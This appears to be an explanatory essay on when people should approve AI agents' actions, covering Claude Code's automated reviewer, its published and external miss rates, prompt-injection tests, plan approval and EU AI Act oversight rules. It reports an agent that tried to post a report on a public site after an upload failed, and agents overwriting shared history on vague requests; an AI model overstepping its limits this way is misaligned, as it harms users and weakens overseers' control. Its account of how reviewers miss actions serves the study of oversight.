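|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Allow one folder | Work on a copy | Works if the originals survive | Until she merges the copy | Seldom needed |
| Delete a database | Withhold the credential | Rehearse on a copy | Works while an archive exists | Weeks or months | Before final erasure |
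| Send an email | Allow drafts only | Can't test the recipient's reaction | Impossible once somebody has read it | Seconds to hours | Before sending |
| Make a payment | Cap the amount | Can't show whether she wants the purchase | At best a refund | A day for new payees | Above the cap |
| Publish a page | Allow drafts only | Preview it privately | Can't recall readers' copies | Until the next morning | Every time |

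If the photographer's agent shrinks copies of 900 pictures for her website, she can check the results afterward instead of answering a prompt for each picture. Claude Code allows edits in the working folder without any review, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies this by noting that users can review the edits afterward through version control. A photographer without version control needs snapshots instead, and should keep them until the couple has ordered prints.

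The online shop can usually archive a database instead of deleting it. But if the company has promised to erase customers' data, somebody eventually has to approve the final erasure. An engineer could review all pending erasures once a month, using a list that shows when each database was last used and whether it has a backup.

Email is harder to safeguard because the task usually requires sending it. The photographer can have her agent write drafts all morning, then check the recipients and attachments herself and send the emails together at noon. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health says he took a similar approach by setting Claude Code not to approve emails or Slack messages automatically. This is a customer account published by Anthropic, so it illustrates the practice but isn't evidence that the rule works.

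A spending cap protects the photographer even when she isn't paying attention. In Yan's study of a simulated day, a model passed unrequested purchases to 44 people for approval. Half approved $12 travel insurance, and 17 approved a $25 airport lounge pass. If the agent's card has a monthly limit of $50, the agent can waste at most $50 a month, however many prompts she approves. Larger payments and new payees need her approval, and the prompt should show what she asked for next to the amount and the payee.

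An agent can publish something as a side effect of other work. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead, and an automated reviewer stopped it. The agent needed permission to save the report, but not to choose a public destination for it.

To apply these rules, the software first has to recognize what kind of action the agent is proposing. Yan also built a model that sorted tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a whole category, the model failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. Software should therefore treat an unfamiliar tool as dangerous until somebody checks it.

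### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer takes over part of the approval step.

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder. The reviewer judges most of the remaining actions, including shell commands and network requests.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the results of those calls so that hostile text on a web page can't influence the reviewer directly. It also removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made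 it up.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as these:

- Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session
- Deleting cloud storage in bulk
- Changing a production system
- Sending sensitive data to outsiders
- Merging code that no person has approved

The user can lift the block on one of these actions by clearly asking for it, but she has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "Free some disk space" shouldn't be enough for the agent to delete "Okafor wedding".

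The review has two stages. A fast check gives a one-word answer and is deliberately strict. If it flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates for an earlier version:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
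| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17 percent figure is also imprecise because, with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. A stricter reviewer would catch more of these but also block more actions that users had asked for.

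When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and shows the user a permission prompt. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. This limit brings in a person when the agent is blocked repeatedly, but the user may approve the prompt without reading it, as with any other permission prompt. The limit also doesn't help when the reviewer allows a mistaken action, because only blocks count toward it.

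### Tests by other organizations

The reviewer's performance depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target or the acceptable risk vague. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that external testing found that auto mode missed as many as 81 percent of harmful actions, and that 36.8 percent of actions were outside the reviewer's scope. Auto mode is designed to let most edits in the working folder skip the review, which explains such a gap.

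These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate, because a test made of vague requests is deliberately hard. But people often make vague requests, so the published rate may be too low for someone who tells an agent to "tidy up the server".

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, as an outside tester. Apollo wrote synthetic attacks and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then improved the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12 to 7 percent.

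Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded with Codex's automated reviewer, and 19.03 percent succeeded when the agent had full access and no reviewer.

Auto mode contributed little to Claude's result, since only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even without it. The Codex figures are better evidence that automated review helps, because many more attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. The programmer Simon Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, would like more independent confirmation of the Claude result (Willison, 2026).

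Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of sessions flagged by its safety systems. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3 percent of those under manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. But if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage will be lower even if just as much harm occurs.

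Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns auto mode off for such work and checks each action by hand.

### Prompting for 1,000 actions or for 50

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 5 of them harmful. The software can identify 50 actions as irreversible, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones.

If a person has to review every action and spends 16.3 seconds on each prompt, she needs about 4.5 hours. At the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, she stops 0.7 harmful actions on average. If she reviews only the 50 irreversible actions, with the relevant evidence assembled for her, she spends 33.2 seconds on each, or 28 minutes in total. At the 75.8 percent catch rate in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, she stops 3 harmful actions.

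| Arrangement | Her time | Harmful actions stopped, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| She approves everything, catching 13.6% | 4.5 hours | 0.7 |
| She approves everything, catching 45% | 4.5 hours | 2.3 |
| She approves 50 actions, catching 75.8% | 28 minutes | 3.0 |
| She approves 50 actions, catching 53.9% | 28 minutes | 2.2 |
| An automated reviewer judges everything, missing 17% | None | 4.2 |
| An automated reviewer judges everything, missing 81% | None | 1.0 |

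The comparison between 0.7 and 3 is biased against the first arrangement because it combines figures from different studies. The 16.3-second figure comes from Hossain's volunteers, who caught 45 percent of harmful requests with an ordinary prompt. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and may have spent far less time on each prompt. The times are also medians, so the totals are rough.

The 75.8 percent is probably too high for everyday use, because half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were harmful by design and here only 4 of the 50 are. The 53.9 percent comes from Yan's participants, who decided on actions that a model had passed to them. At that rate, reviewing 50 actions stops about as many harmful ones as reviewing all 1,000 at 45 percent, in about a tenth of the time.

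This arrangement depends on the software finding the right 50 actions. If only one of the five harmful actions is among them, the person stops 0.8 harmful actions on average at the higher catch rate, hardly more than Anthropic's testers would stop by checking everything. Reversing any harmful action left out of the 50 also requires a working undo and somebody who notices the damage.

The last two rows show why independent tests of automated reviewers matter. At the published rates, the reviewer does better than any of the human arrangements and blocks only about four harmless actions, but at the miss rate from external testing, it does worse than most of them. Using a person and an automated reviewer together would help if the person catches errors that the reviewer misses, but a vague request could mislead both.

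Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built something similar to this combination. A small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Hossain and colleagues use software that tracks where each file's contents came from and classifies an action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. They propose sending the unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. In a test with simulated attacks, blocking both forbidden and unknown actions reduced harmful effects from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one agent, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100.

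### Approving the plan

A person can also approve a plan before the agent begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it can't edit anything until the user accepts the proposal. The user can let the agent carry out the plan in auto mode, choose to review each edit, or ask it to keep planning.

A plan can reveal a mistake early. If the photographer reads "delete all folders older than a year" in the plan, she can object before the agent picks any folders. An agent can also ask what she means while she is still thinking about the task. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which clarifying questions improved agents' success on vague programming tasks by up to 74 percent.

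However, approving a plan doesn't mean approving every effect of carrying it out. The photographer may accept "delete the trial exports" and never learn that the agent selected "Okafor wedding". The plan should name the target of every irreversible step, and the software should ask again if the target changes. Hossain and colleagues' software similarly ties each approval to the exact details the person reviewed.

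A single approval at the start or end may not be enough for a long task. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end. Their preference doesn't show how many errors they caught. Still, the moment just before an irreversible step is a sensible place for a checkpoint, since an error found there has usually done no lasting damage.

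### Whether a person should approve every consequential act

Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people in these decisions because requests are often imprecise, and some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, where even a perfect model couldn't infer it. An attacker who can manipulate an agent may also be able to manipulate the model that reviews it. When a user sets a limit or approves an action herself, the system doesn't have to infer what she wants.

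Accountability is another reason. If an agent sends a client's money to the wrong account, the client will want somebody to answer for it, and a company can't pass that responsibility to a model. The Gusto engineer says the same about his own work: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

These are good arguments for letting people set the limits, but weaker ones for prompting them at every step. Someone who approves 300 actions without reading them is formally responsible for them but has prevented no mistakes. Wang and colleagues themselves say that current approval systems overburden people, and recommend letting low-risk actions through automatically. Their claim that none of 21 production systems used a model to judge the user's intent as of April 2026 also fits poorly with auto mode, which Ji and colleagues were already testing that month.

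Some evidence suggests that agents take fewer unrequested actions when they have to ask before continuing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that OpenHands, which asks, took far fewer such actions than Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. But these products differ in many other ways, so asking may not be the cause.

The better policy is probably to have a person decide what the agent may do, approve its plan and examine the few irreversible steps. That person remains accountable for the rest of the work, as a manager is for delegated tasks. A hospital or bank may reasonably require approval for many more actions, but it should then give reviewers enough time and evidence to find errors, and test whether they do.

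The European Union's AI Act is compatible with this approach. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, with measures suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it has no separate rule for irreversible ones. However, it generally requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it.

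Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stop the system in a safe state. This matters for agents because stopping a task partway can be worse than finishing it or never starting it. If an agent moving customer records deletes each old record before writing the new one, an engineer who stops it between those steps loses a record. The agent should write and check the new record before deleting the old one, so that she can stop it at any moment without losing data.
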